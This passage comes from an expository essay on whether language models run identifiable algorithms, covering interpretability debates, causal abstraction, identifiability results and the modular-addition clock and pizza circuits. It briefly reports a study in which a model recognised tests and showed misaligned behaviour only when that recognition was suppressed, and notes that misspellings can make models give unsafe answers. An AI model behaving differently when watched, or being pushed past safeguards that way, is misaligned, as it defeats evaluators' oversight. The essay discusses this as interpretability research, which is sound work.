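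The law about curvature does well by these standards, but it does not show whether a network completes the "wug" sentence by search. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, because functions that carry meaning are hard to express in mathematics. Their example is a function that separates dogs from cats using pixel values, and they remark that the difficulty of writing down such a function is why people invented deep learning. They promise a theory of training and of coarse statistics, whereas Kelly's theory must also cover the algorithms that operate on meaningful representations.

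Solving some of the open problems they list would help close this gap. They ask for a mathematical definition of a feature, and some theorists have begun to derive the geometry of features from correlations in the data. They also ask whether training favours simple functions, and whether this leads to sparse features and circuits. Many researchers believe training does favour simple functions, but they have characterised this bias precisely only in special cases. If the bias were general, training would not simply pick up whatever computation happened to work, and Wolfram's comparison to a wall would be misleading.

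### Concepts as approximations

An older dispute concerns whether anyone can state a network's algorithm in terms of concepts. In the 1980s psychologists modelled memory and language with connectionist networks, which were early, very small neural networks. Donald Broadbent argued that these networks described only how the brain implements a psychological process. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who had developed some of the networks, replied that the networks were theories of the process's algorithm. In 1988 Paul Smolensky argued that rules about concepts describe such networks only approximately.

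Each answer implies a different kind of middle-level theory. If Broadbent's view holds for a language model that puts English verbs into the past tense, the model's algorithm could be "add -ed" plus a list of exceptions, and the weights would be just one way of running it. The theory could then treat language models as programs that manipulate symbols. If Rumelhart and McClelland are right, the algorithm is the flow of activation through the network, and the theory would have to be about vectors. If Smolensky is right, "add -ed" would be a useful summary that sometimes fails, and the theory would have to go below the level of concepts to explain the failures.

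*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) proposes to resolve the dispute with Marr's levels. Symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem at the computational level. The network's processes, which are not symbolic, belong to the algorithmic level and approximate the symbolic solution.

Griffiths and colleagues mainly target an argument that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". Symbolic systems have this property by construction, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lacked it and so could not be models of the mind. But language models now also combine familiar elements in new ways. Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training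 data. They conclude that such behaviour is no longer good evidence for symbolic processing in people. By the same reasoning, it is not good evidence for it in language models.

Language models' errors also suggest that the fit is only approximate. Griffiths and colleagues note that a change in capitalisation or a misspelling can lead a model to give an unsafe answer it would otherwise withhold. They leave open whether networks implement symbols, do without them or do something in between, though they think something in between is likely. They want researchers to look inside the networks to find out.

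If Smolensky's view applies to language models, a theory about concepts could not be exact, but it could still succeed if its errors were predictable. Newton's laws are only approximately true, but physicists know how large the errors are and when they matter. Suppose the rule "find the earlier occurrence and repeat what followed it" predicts a model's output for 95% of a set of texts. If most of the failures occur when the earlier occurrence is thousands of words back, a theory can include both the rule and its limit. If only the full weights can predict the failures, the rule summarises the model's behaviour but does little to explain it.

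### Several explanations instead of one theory

Researchers already explain language models in many ways. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies these explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and how far they generalise. It applies the scheme to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to get new examples right only much later. Explaining how an ability arises in training is different from explaining how the finished model uses it, so neither explanation can replace the other. A pluralist concludes that the science needs a collection of partial explanations and may never need a single theory.

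Research on grokking shows why this is attractive. Some researchers attribute the delay before a network generalises to useful features forming late, some describe the circuit that comes to do the task, and others study geometry. In one comparison, a network's activations for each class formed tight clusters while it was still memorising, but a measure of the flatness of the loss changed sharply only when the network began to generalise. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) suggests that the competing accounts may describe different aspects of the same process at different levels. If so, researchers don't need to choose between them, but the shared process also gives a theory something to unify.

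*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares a language model to a jury whose members change every morning and leave notes on a shared table for the next day's panel. The table is the residual stream, and the jurors are the many mechanisms that read from it and write to it. These mechanisms vary in reliability, as some jurors reason well and others judge witnesses by their manner. If some jurors had stayed at home, others would have done their share of the work. Similarly, several different combinations of mechanisms may be enough for a task, and no single mechanism may be indispensable. On this view, the question of which algorithm a model uses for a task may have no single answer.

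There could still be one theory of how the mechanisms combine. Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is Lyon and then asks for the capital. A mechanism that recalls facts adds 3 to the model's score for "Paris", while one that copies from the prompt adds 2 to its score for "Lyon". The network converts scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so a lead of 1 makes "Paris" about 2.7 times as likely as "Lyon". If a second copying mechanism adds another 2 to "Lyon", then "Lyon" becomes about 2.7 times as likely as "Paris". A single theory that predicted these contributions for new prompts would cover many mechanisms and partly meet Kelly's requirement on composition.

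Simon and colleagues also expect several kinds of explanation to survive. They distinguish the physics of deep learning (learning mechanics) from its biology (the study of features and circuits) and its psychology (the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals). They compare these roughly to Marr's levels, with biology in the middle. They hope that learning mechanics can do for the study of circuits what evolution does for anatomy, which is to explain why the structures are as they are without replacing the study of them. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls models snapshots of a process and argues that a science of AI must study why behaviours emerge in training.

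This kind of pluralism is compatible with Kelly's proposal, unless the connections between the levels turn out to differ from one behaviour to the next.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Even if a theory is possible, it might not be worth the effort. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind studies the internal workings of trained networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer them completely. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks" that researchers can carry out on today's models.

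The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better. The researchers did not need a deep understanding of the model to get this result.

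Nanda's team also thinks complete reverse-engineering is still far off. Networks store many features in overlapping directions, and when an experimenter disables one part, others may compensate. Sparse autoencoders reproduce activations with a significant error that "shows no signs of going away". Models also increasingly work by generating long texts and using tools, which makes their algorithms more complex. The team wants ambitious work to continue as "one bet among several", but thinks most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere.

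That same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking for himself, defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic methods to debugging with print statements, which give a little information at a time and can mislead. Full understanding would be more like a debugger, which can expose many false assumptions at once. He also argues that people who don't know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

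Gao cites simpler circuits as evidence of progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not cover the MLPs. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not entirely fair, because his team trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing model. Gao also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding devised so far, and concedes that full understanding may be impossible. A commenter on his post thought it was impossible, because models contain more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind.

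These obstacles count more against a complete description of a model than against a theory. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic suggesting that most of a network's features may be too rare for researchers ever to detect, which would rule out a full catalogue. But astronomers have a theory of how stars form and burn without having catalogued every star. A middle-level theory could explain which features form and how networks use them while leaving most of them unlisted. Testing it would still require enough reliable findings, and errors in sparse autoencoders and compensation between a network's parts make those harder to obtain.

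A theory could also pass the pragmatists' own test. Nanda's team accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task when the aim is to understand something. For example, a theory might predict from the training data which small change to a prompt would stop a model from deceiving its user. If the prediction held for several models, it would show that the theory was useful, even if no one had reverse-engineered those models.

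Learning mechanics already has some practical uses. Engineers have to choose a learning rate before they train a model, and under the usual settings the best value changes with the width of the network. Theorists analysed what happens as width grows towards infinity and found a way to scale the settings that keeps the best value nearly constant. Engineers can now find a good learning rate on small networks and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues cite such "local theories" in reply to sceptics who think language models are too complex for theory. They agree that a theory of whole language models will take a long time, but partial results can be useful sooner. However, these results make training cheaper, and there is no comparable practical benefit yet from a general theory of the algorithms that models learn.

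In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected to judging research by its foreseeable benefits, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Citing Newton and Darwin also leaves out the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing, so the two examples are poor evidence of how often such research succeeds.

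Simon and colleagues also respond to the suggestion that human work on a theory is wasteful because AI will understand itself before people understand it. They answer that theory is useful now, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow. The second answer is a forecast, and rapid progress in AI could prove it wrong. The third would hold even if AI did all the research, but it would then be a reason to want a theory, not a reason for people to develop it.

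## Formal results on whether evidence can single out one algorithm

Researchers can test a middle-level theory only against algorithms they have already identified in particular models. To identify one, they need a standard for when a network runs an algorithm, and evidence that only one algorithm meets it. Much of the formal work on this problem uses the standard of causal abstraction, which compares the effects of interventions on an algorithm with those of matching interventions on a network. Several results published since 2025 show that very different algorithms can meet this standard in the same network.

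### Causal abstraction

The definition starts with the algorithm, which researchers draw as a causal graph where each variable depends on the variables that have arrows leading to it. Suppose the task is to read four digits, a, b, c and d, and decide whether (a = b) = (c = d). The answer is "yes" if both pairs contain equal digits or if neither does. In one algorithm, P records whether a = b, Q records whether c = d, and the answer is "yes" if P and Q agree. Another algorithm could compute P and then get the answer directly from P, c and d, without storing Q. The two algorithms always give the same answers, so we cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. But the graph also determines what would happen if someone set P to "false" regardless of a and b.

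An alignment map specifies which part of the network's activity corresponds to which variable. The simplest maps assign each variable to a group of neurons. These often fail because trained networks mix variables together. If one neuron holds p + q and another holds p − q, neither corresponds to p, but half their sum does. Researchers therefore let the map first transform the activations into new coordinates. The transformation must be invertible so that they can change a coordinate and then convert the result back into activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on the equality task in which no groups of neurons matched P and Q, but rotating the activation space was enough to reveal both.

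An interchange intervention, like the swap between France and Germany, can test the algorithm and the map together:

1. Run the network on a "source" input and a "base" input up to the same layer.
2. Apply the map to both sets of activations, and replace the base's coordinates for P with the source's.
3. Convert the coordinates back into activations and let the network finish.
4. In the algorithm, keep the base input but give P the value it has for the source input, and compute the answer.

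Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For N swaps with base inputs bᵢ and source inputs sᵢ:

IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ [network(bᵢ, P from sᵢ) = algorithm(bᵢ, P from sᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A perfect score is 1, or 100%.

### A swap worked by hand

Geiger and colleagues construct a small network for the equality task with weights chosen by hand. The four neurons in its first layer compute a − b, b − a, c − d and d − c, with zero in place of any negative result. The first two neurons are therefore both zero exactly when a = b. The later layers add these two to get the gap between a and b, add the other two to get the gap between c and d, and compute:

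|gap₁ − gap₂| − 0.99 × (gap₁ + gap₂)

A positive result means "no", and anything else means "yes".

For the base input 3, 3, 5, 2, the first layer holds 0, 0, 3, 0, so the gaps are 0 and 3. The result is 3 − 2.97 = 0.03, which means "no". For the source input 4, 1, 7, 7, the first layer holds 3, 0, 0, 0. The map assigns P to the first two neurons, so we copy their values from the source run into the base run and get 3, 0, 3, 0. Both gaps are now 3 and the result is 0 − 5.94 = −5.94, which means "yes". In the algorithm, the swap makes P false. Q is already false, so P and Q agree and the answer is also "yes".

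A faulty map that assigned P to the first neuron alone would also pass this test, because the second neuron is zero in both runs. But if the source is 1, 4, 7, 7, the first layer holds 0, 3, 0, 0, and copying the first neuron changes nothing, so the network still outputs "no" while the algorithm gives "yes". Over these two swaps, the faulty map has an IIA of 50%.

### An exhaustive search of a tiny network

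Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has only 18 connections, so there are 262,144 possible subsets of connections, few enough for a computer to check them all. They ran each subset as a candidate circuit, with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

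Next they interpreted each circuit by matching its neurons to logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. One neuron can match more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.9 when one is true and 1.7 when both are true. The neuron is an OR gate if we count everything above 0.5 as "true", but an AND gate if we count only values above 1.3.

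Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both results are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks that either result is true. They found 159 ways to map these algorithms onto the network with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm, so interventions could not determine which one the network was using.

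There may be so many interpretations partly because the method allows only true and false values. The neuron in the example roughly adds its inputs, and the OR and AND readings are both partial descriptions of that sum. They conflict only because of this restriction. It is unclear from the counts how many of the interpretations would merge if the algorithms could include addition.

The number of explanations grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Language models use the same weights for far more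 than four tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

A language model has too many possible circuits to search exhaustively. Circuit researchers usually divide GPT-2 Small into about 32,500 connections, and the number of possible subsets of these connections has almost 10,000 digits. To get some evidence about larger networks, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its small final layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could connect to any of these.

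Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that finding the smallest circuit that does a task has no shortcut comparable to those computers use for sorting. A computer can alphabetise a list of 100 names instantly, even though the list has more possible orders than there are atoms in the observable universe. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite the proof as their reason for not requiring circuits to be minimal. Such results concern the hardest cases, and trained networks may be easier. In practice researchers use approximate methods, which cannot guarantee that a circuit is the smallest or the only one.

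### Searches in pretrained models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task. One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. They found a set of connections that could do this with all other connections zeroed out, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, and both chose the right name every time. Only 11 connections appeared in every set across 20 searches with the penalty, compared with 20 connections across 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point.

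The circuits had something important in common despite their small overlap. Chen and colleagues found that three connections could reach 86.7% accuracy on their own. When they removed these three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing between the two names. A new search without them found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when they searched separately for each order of the names in the sentences, they found accurate circuits that didn't use the three connections. Whether those connections are essential therefore depends on whether the two orders count as one task or two.

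Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active side by side in the intact model. But when they removed the first set from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, although more than 90% of the second set remained. This result fits poorly with their conclusion, because an independent second mechanism should have kept working.

A smaller study by Yavuz (2026), *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of neurons in three pretrained models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Reaching the answer, Scar, requires first working out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The models then preferred "Simba". Yavuz repeated this for all 4,096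 subsets of the 12 neurons and for other two-step questions.

A few neurons were often enough to change the answer. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, such pairs existed for 3 out of 10 in one model, 7 out of 10 in another and 7 out of 8 in the third. They were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing some of the data.

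We would expect this if the neurons' effects add up, and Yavuz found that they nearly do. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.5 points and each of 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1. Any four of them can then change the answer, which gives 495 different minimal subsets, but all of them work by the same mechanism. Chen and colleagues give a similar theoretical explanation for their own result, which is that many different sets of connections have nearly the same sum. Counting sufficient subsets can therefore suggest that a network has many algorithms when it has one algorithm with many interchangeable parts.

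### Maps that fit any algorithm

The results so far concern which parts of a network matter. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a deeper problem with the alignment map. They proved that if a network solves a task, some alignment map gives a perfect IIA for any algorithm that solves it too. The theorem has four other assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
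- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

A small circuit described by Geiger and colleagues shows how a map can achieve this. The circuit computes P, whether a = b, and separately computes the final answer R directly from the four inputs. It outputs R and never uses P. No part of it computes Q, whether c = d, but a map can define Q as "P agrees with R", because the two agree exactly when c = d. For the input 3, 3, 5, 2, P is true and R is "no", so the map correctly makes Q false.

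Suppose we set P to false and keep Q false. Converting these values back requires an R that disagrees with P, so the map sets R to "yes". The circuit then outputs "yes", as the algorithm with P and Q requires, even though changing P alone would have had no effect on this circuit. The swap succeeded because the map computed the right answer and wrote it into R. Under Sutter and colleagues' assumptions, the activations contain the whole input and can produce any answer, so a sufficiently complicated map can always do something similar.

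Their experiments show that such maps can be learned from data. They trained small networks on the equality task and tested three kinds of map: groups of neurons, linear maps and non-linear maps, which were themselves neural networks. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm with P and Q was high in the early layers but fell sharply in the third. Researchers could easily take this as evidence of where the network computes P and Q. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and even networks with random weights scored more than 80%.

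Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models on the same kind of sentence about two people that Chen and colleagues used. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. With a non-linear map, randomly initialised models reached an IIA of 100%. These models could not do the task, so the theorem does not apply to them and the finding is only experimental. IIA measures how well the outputs matched the algorithm after the swaps, and the map could learn the right outputs from its training data.

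The map needed for a high IIA became simpler during training. The Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The most complex map had a near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training began. Simpler non-linear maps reached a perfect score only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The linear score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. So a trained network differs from a random one in how simple a map can be and still reach a high IIA, but a high IIA alone does not reveal this difference.

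Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but every algorithm fits if they allow any map. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

### Rocks, walls and neural networks

Philosophers met a similar problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam (1988) argued that ordinary physical objects implement every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. A rock passes through a series of physical states as its temperature and other properties change. If a machine goes through states A, B, A, we can label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second "B", and under that labeling the rock implements the machine. John Searle (1992) said that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar,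 because some pattern in its molecules' movement matched the program.

David Chalmers replied that implementation requires more than a matching sequence. The system's parts must correspond to the machine's parts and affect one another in the same way, including in situations that never arise. Searle's wall fails this test because it would not respond correctly if someone "typed" a different letter. Causal abstraction is a precise version of this requirement. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because it holds although the maps respect interventions.

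They accept its conclusion for a minimal sense of "implement". Anyone who has the map can control the network and predict its answer after every intervention the algorithm describes. But they argue that not every implementation in this sense explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also help predict what the system will do with new inputs.

Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces, are alike in being both "same" or both "different". If the child works out "same" or "different" for each pair and compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too. A map fitted to the shapes and faces in the experiment gives no reason to expect this. One of Sutter and colleagues' own tests supports the distinction. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low IIA on sentences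 with different names.

Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the maps are hard to find, because Sutter's team could not learn them even with complex networks. But the team had this difficulty with only one of the three algorithms in the equality experiments, the one whose intermediate variable was a copy of the first input. Non-linear maps did very well for the other two. The difficulty of learning the maps is therefore weaker protection against triviality than their failure on new inputs.

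### Which maps to allow

The most common constraint is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues advise this when there is independent reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. Their intuition is that the linear results are the meaningful ones, because those results follow the model's performance, but they admit that they cannot justify this formally. However, IIA with linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

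Geiger and colleagues defend a broader principle that the map should pick out variables in a form the network uses. This partly supports linear maps, because a later layer can easily read a linear combination of activations. They cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would answer unfamiliar versions of a task correctly. They know of no case where a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables this way, with a vector's direction encoding the symbol and its size encoding the symbol's position. The right constraint may therefore depend on the kind of network and the task.

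Other philosophers would restrict the maps to "natural" properties, or require an independent account of what a state represents before counting it as part of a computation. Geiger and colleagues point out that such restrictions need a justification other than prediction and control under intervention, since the unrestricted maps already provide both.

None of these constraints guarantees a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues' 159 mappings assigned variables directly to groups of neurons, with no learned transformation, and still supported two algorithms. Restricting the allowed mappings can avoid the result that every algorithm fits every network, but several algorithms may still fit the same network.

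### Controls and richer interventions

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scanner measured so many locations that some matched by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need similar statistical care, starting with a comparison against networks with random weights.

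One experiment in the paper used BERT, an earlier language model. Simple classifiers could predict the sentiment of film reviews from its activations better than chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on activations from copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information was already in the words, and the random layers had not destroyed it.

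Comparing a set of neurons with random ones is not enough to show what information the set holds. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from a different capital question also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they could not have held the answer to any one of them.

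A control can expose a false explanation, but it cannot choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer interventions for this and gives a small example. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the network's behaviour. A rule that selects the smallest circuit would pick A or B alone, which would be wrong. But if we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes.

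Interventions identify the right explanation here because there are only four candidates, including the empty circuit, and we know which nodes to change. In a language model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the competing explanations. According to the paper, a high IIA for one explanation does not rule out a high IIA for an incompatible one, so researchers have to test the alternatives too.

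The paper addresses an expected objection from realists, who hold that a network really does run one particular algorithm. It says that its argument is compatible with this view. But a realist who wants to discover the algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out, so identifiability matters to realists at least as much as to anyone else. When the evidence fits more than one explanation, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

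### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

Sun and Toneva try to avoid choosing between explanations by asking only whether two networks share an explanation. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two networks share an algorithm, they make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit for the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant and the other network should each be the closer match about half the time.

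Each round of the test makes this comparison once in each direction, and scores a point whenever a network is closer to its own variant. With s points in n rounds, the measure, which they call congruity, is:

1 − |s/n − 1|

If 100 rounds give 105 points, congruity is 0.95 and the networks are hard to tell apart, whereas 195 points would give a congruity of 0.05.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The networks decided whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each, with different weights and architectures. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between those with different sorting procedures, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the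 measure also reflected broad similarities between procedures.

They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing sentences with the right name. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. Earlier studies of the circuits themselves also found them alike within each family but different between families. The Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, so researchers might be able to study a small model and apply the result to a large one.

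The identification problem still partly applies to this method. The method relies on a circuit to determine which parts of a network can safely change, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that different searches could find different circuits. It also measures similarity with linear maps, so it would miss an algorithm that two networks share but encode in ways that no linear map relates. Models in one family share much of their design and training text, so their activations could be similar for reasons other than a shared algorithm. The networks with known procedures are better evidence on this last point because their architectures varied.

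### Identification and existence

All these results concern whether evidence can identify a network's algorithm, and none of them shows that networks lack algorithms. Méloux and colleagues found that too many descriptions fitted their network. Sutter and colleagues' theorem raises a different problem, for the claim that language models contain algorithms. If every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, that claim is true but uninformative. It has content only if both the algorithm and the map between it and the network must be simple and hold for new inputs. The maps that fitted random networks were themselves neural networks, and when Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on new names, it failed.

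Some rival descriptions may be equally good. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions. If two algorithms made the same predictions for every intervention on a network and every new input, a theory could use either. The XOR algorithms are a harder case because they describe the network as taking different intermediate steps.

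This ambiguity indirectly affects whether a theory can generalize across models. Suppose both XOR algorithms fit each of two models, but one team describes the first model as using one algorithm and another team describes the second model as using the other. The teams would report a difference between the models that came only from their choice of description. Both teams need to test both algorithms on both models before anyone can count such a difference against a general theory.

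## Complete algorithms found in small networks, and how they form

Small networks trained on a single mathematical task are the easiest place to look for a complete algorithm. Researchers know the mathematics and can test an explanation on every possible input. These networks also take so little compute to train that researchers can train hundreds of them, check whether the same algorithm appears from different starting weights, and follow it as it forms. If researchers found no definite algorithm even under these conditions, they would have little reason to expect one in a language model.

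### Modular addition as rotation

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, called the modulus, like the hours on a clock. For example, 8 + 7 = 3 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

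They found that the network represents numbers as angles. Modulo 12, each unit is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. Adding them gives 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is the angle for 3.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle. Its first table of weights, the embedding, supplies these coordinates for each input. The attention and MLP layers then combine them according to two trigonometric identities:

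cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates are (−0.5, −0.866) for 8 and (−0.866, −0.5) for 7. The first identity gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The resulting point, (0, 1), lies at 90°, as expected.

To read off the answer, the network gives every candidate a score. If z is the candidate's angle, the score is:

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

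This is a weighted sum of two numbers that the network has already computed, so fixed weights are enough to compute it. In the example, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

With a modulus of 113, neighbouring numbers on such a circle are only about 3° apart. The right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the answer. The network avoids this by using several circles, each with its own frequency, which is the number of full turns it makes as the input runs from 0 to 113. The main network used frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, so if all five circles counted equally, its total would be 5, while the next number up would total about −2.

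To test this explanation, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas, each in a single frequency. This raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially. But when they removed all the other frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so those had been acting as noise.

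They also identified ten directions in the MLP's activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

This is stronger evidence than most circuit studies provide, because the explanation gives approximate values for the activations on every input as well as identifying the parts that matter. The results were broadly the same for other prime moduli and for networks with more layers. They are very clear evidence that explanations of this kind can exist.

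### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock algorithm and argued that some networks use a different one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in some of these networks they fixed the attention weights at a constant value. The clock algorithm requires multiplying quantities that depend on the network's inputs. Attention normally lets a network do this, but constant attention does not.

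In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle. The numbers 8 and 7, which add up to 3 modulo 12, have their midpoint at 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint is at 45°, on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line, and each other answer has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer from the line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute, instead of multiplication.

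The pizza algorithm works poorly when its two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. A pizza network should therefore be less confident when its inputs are nearly opposite, while a clock network's confidence should not depend on the distance between them.

Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where the score of the correct answer depends entirely on the distance, to 1, where it does not depend on the distance at all. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its output and the clock formula 75%. When they varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, networks switched from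 pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks switched at stronger attention.

Most of their networks fit neither description. Among one-layer networks that had learned the task perfectly, only 34% had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. The threshold was strict, so some of the rest may have come close, but others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the team did not work out their algorithms.

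This seems to count against a general theory, because if changing one setting produces a different algorithm for adding two numbers, language models could have a separate algorithm for every task and every training run. However, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

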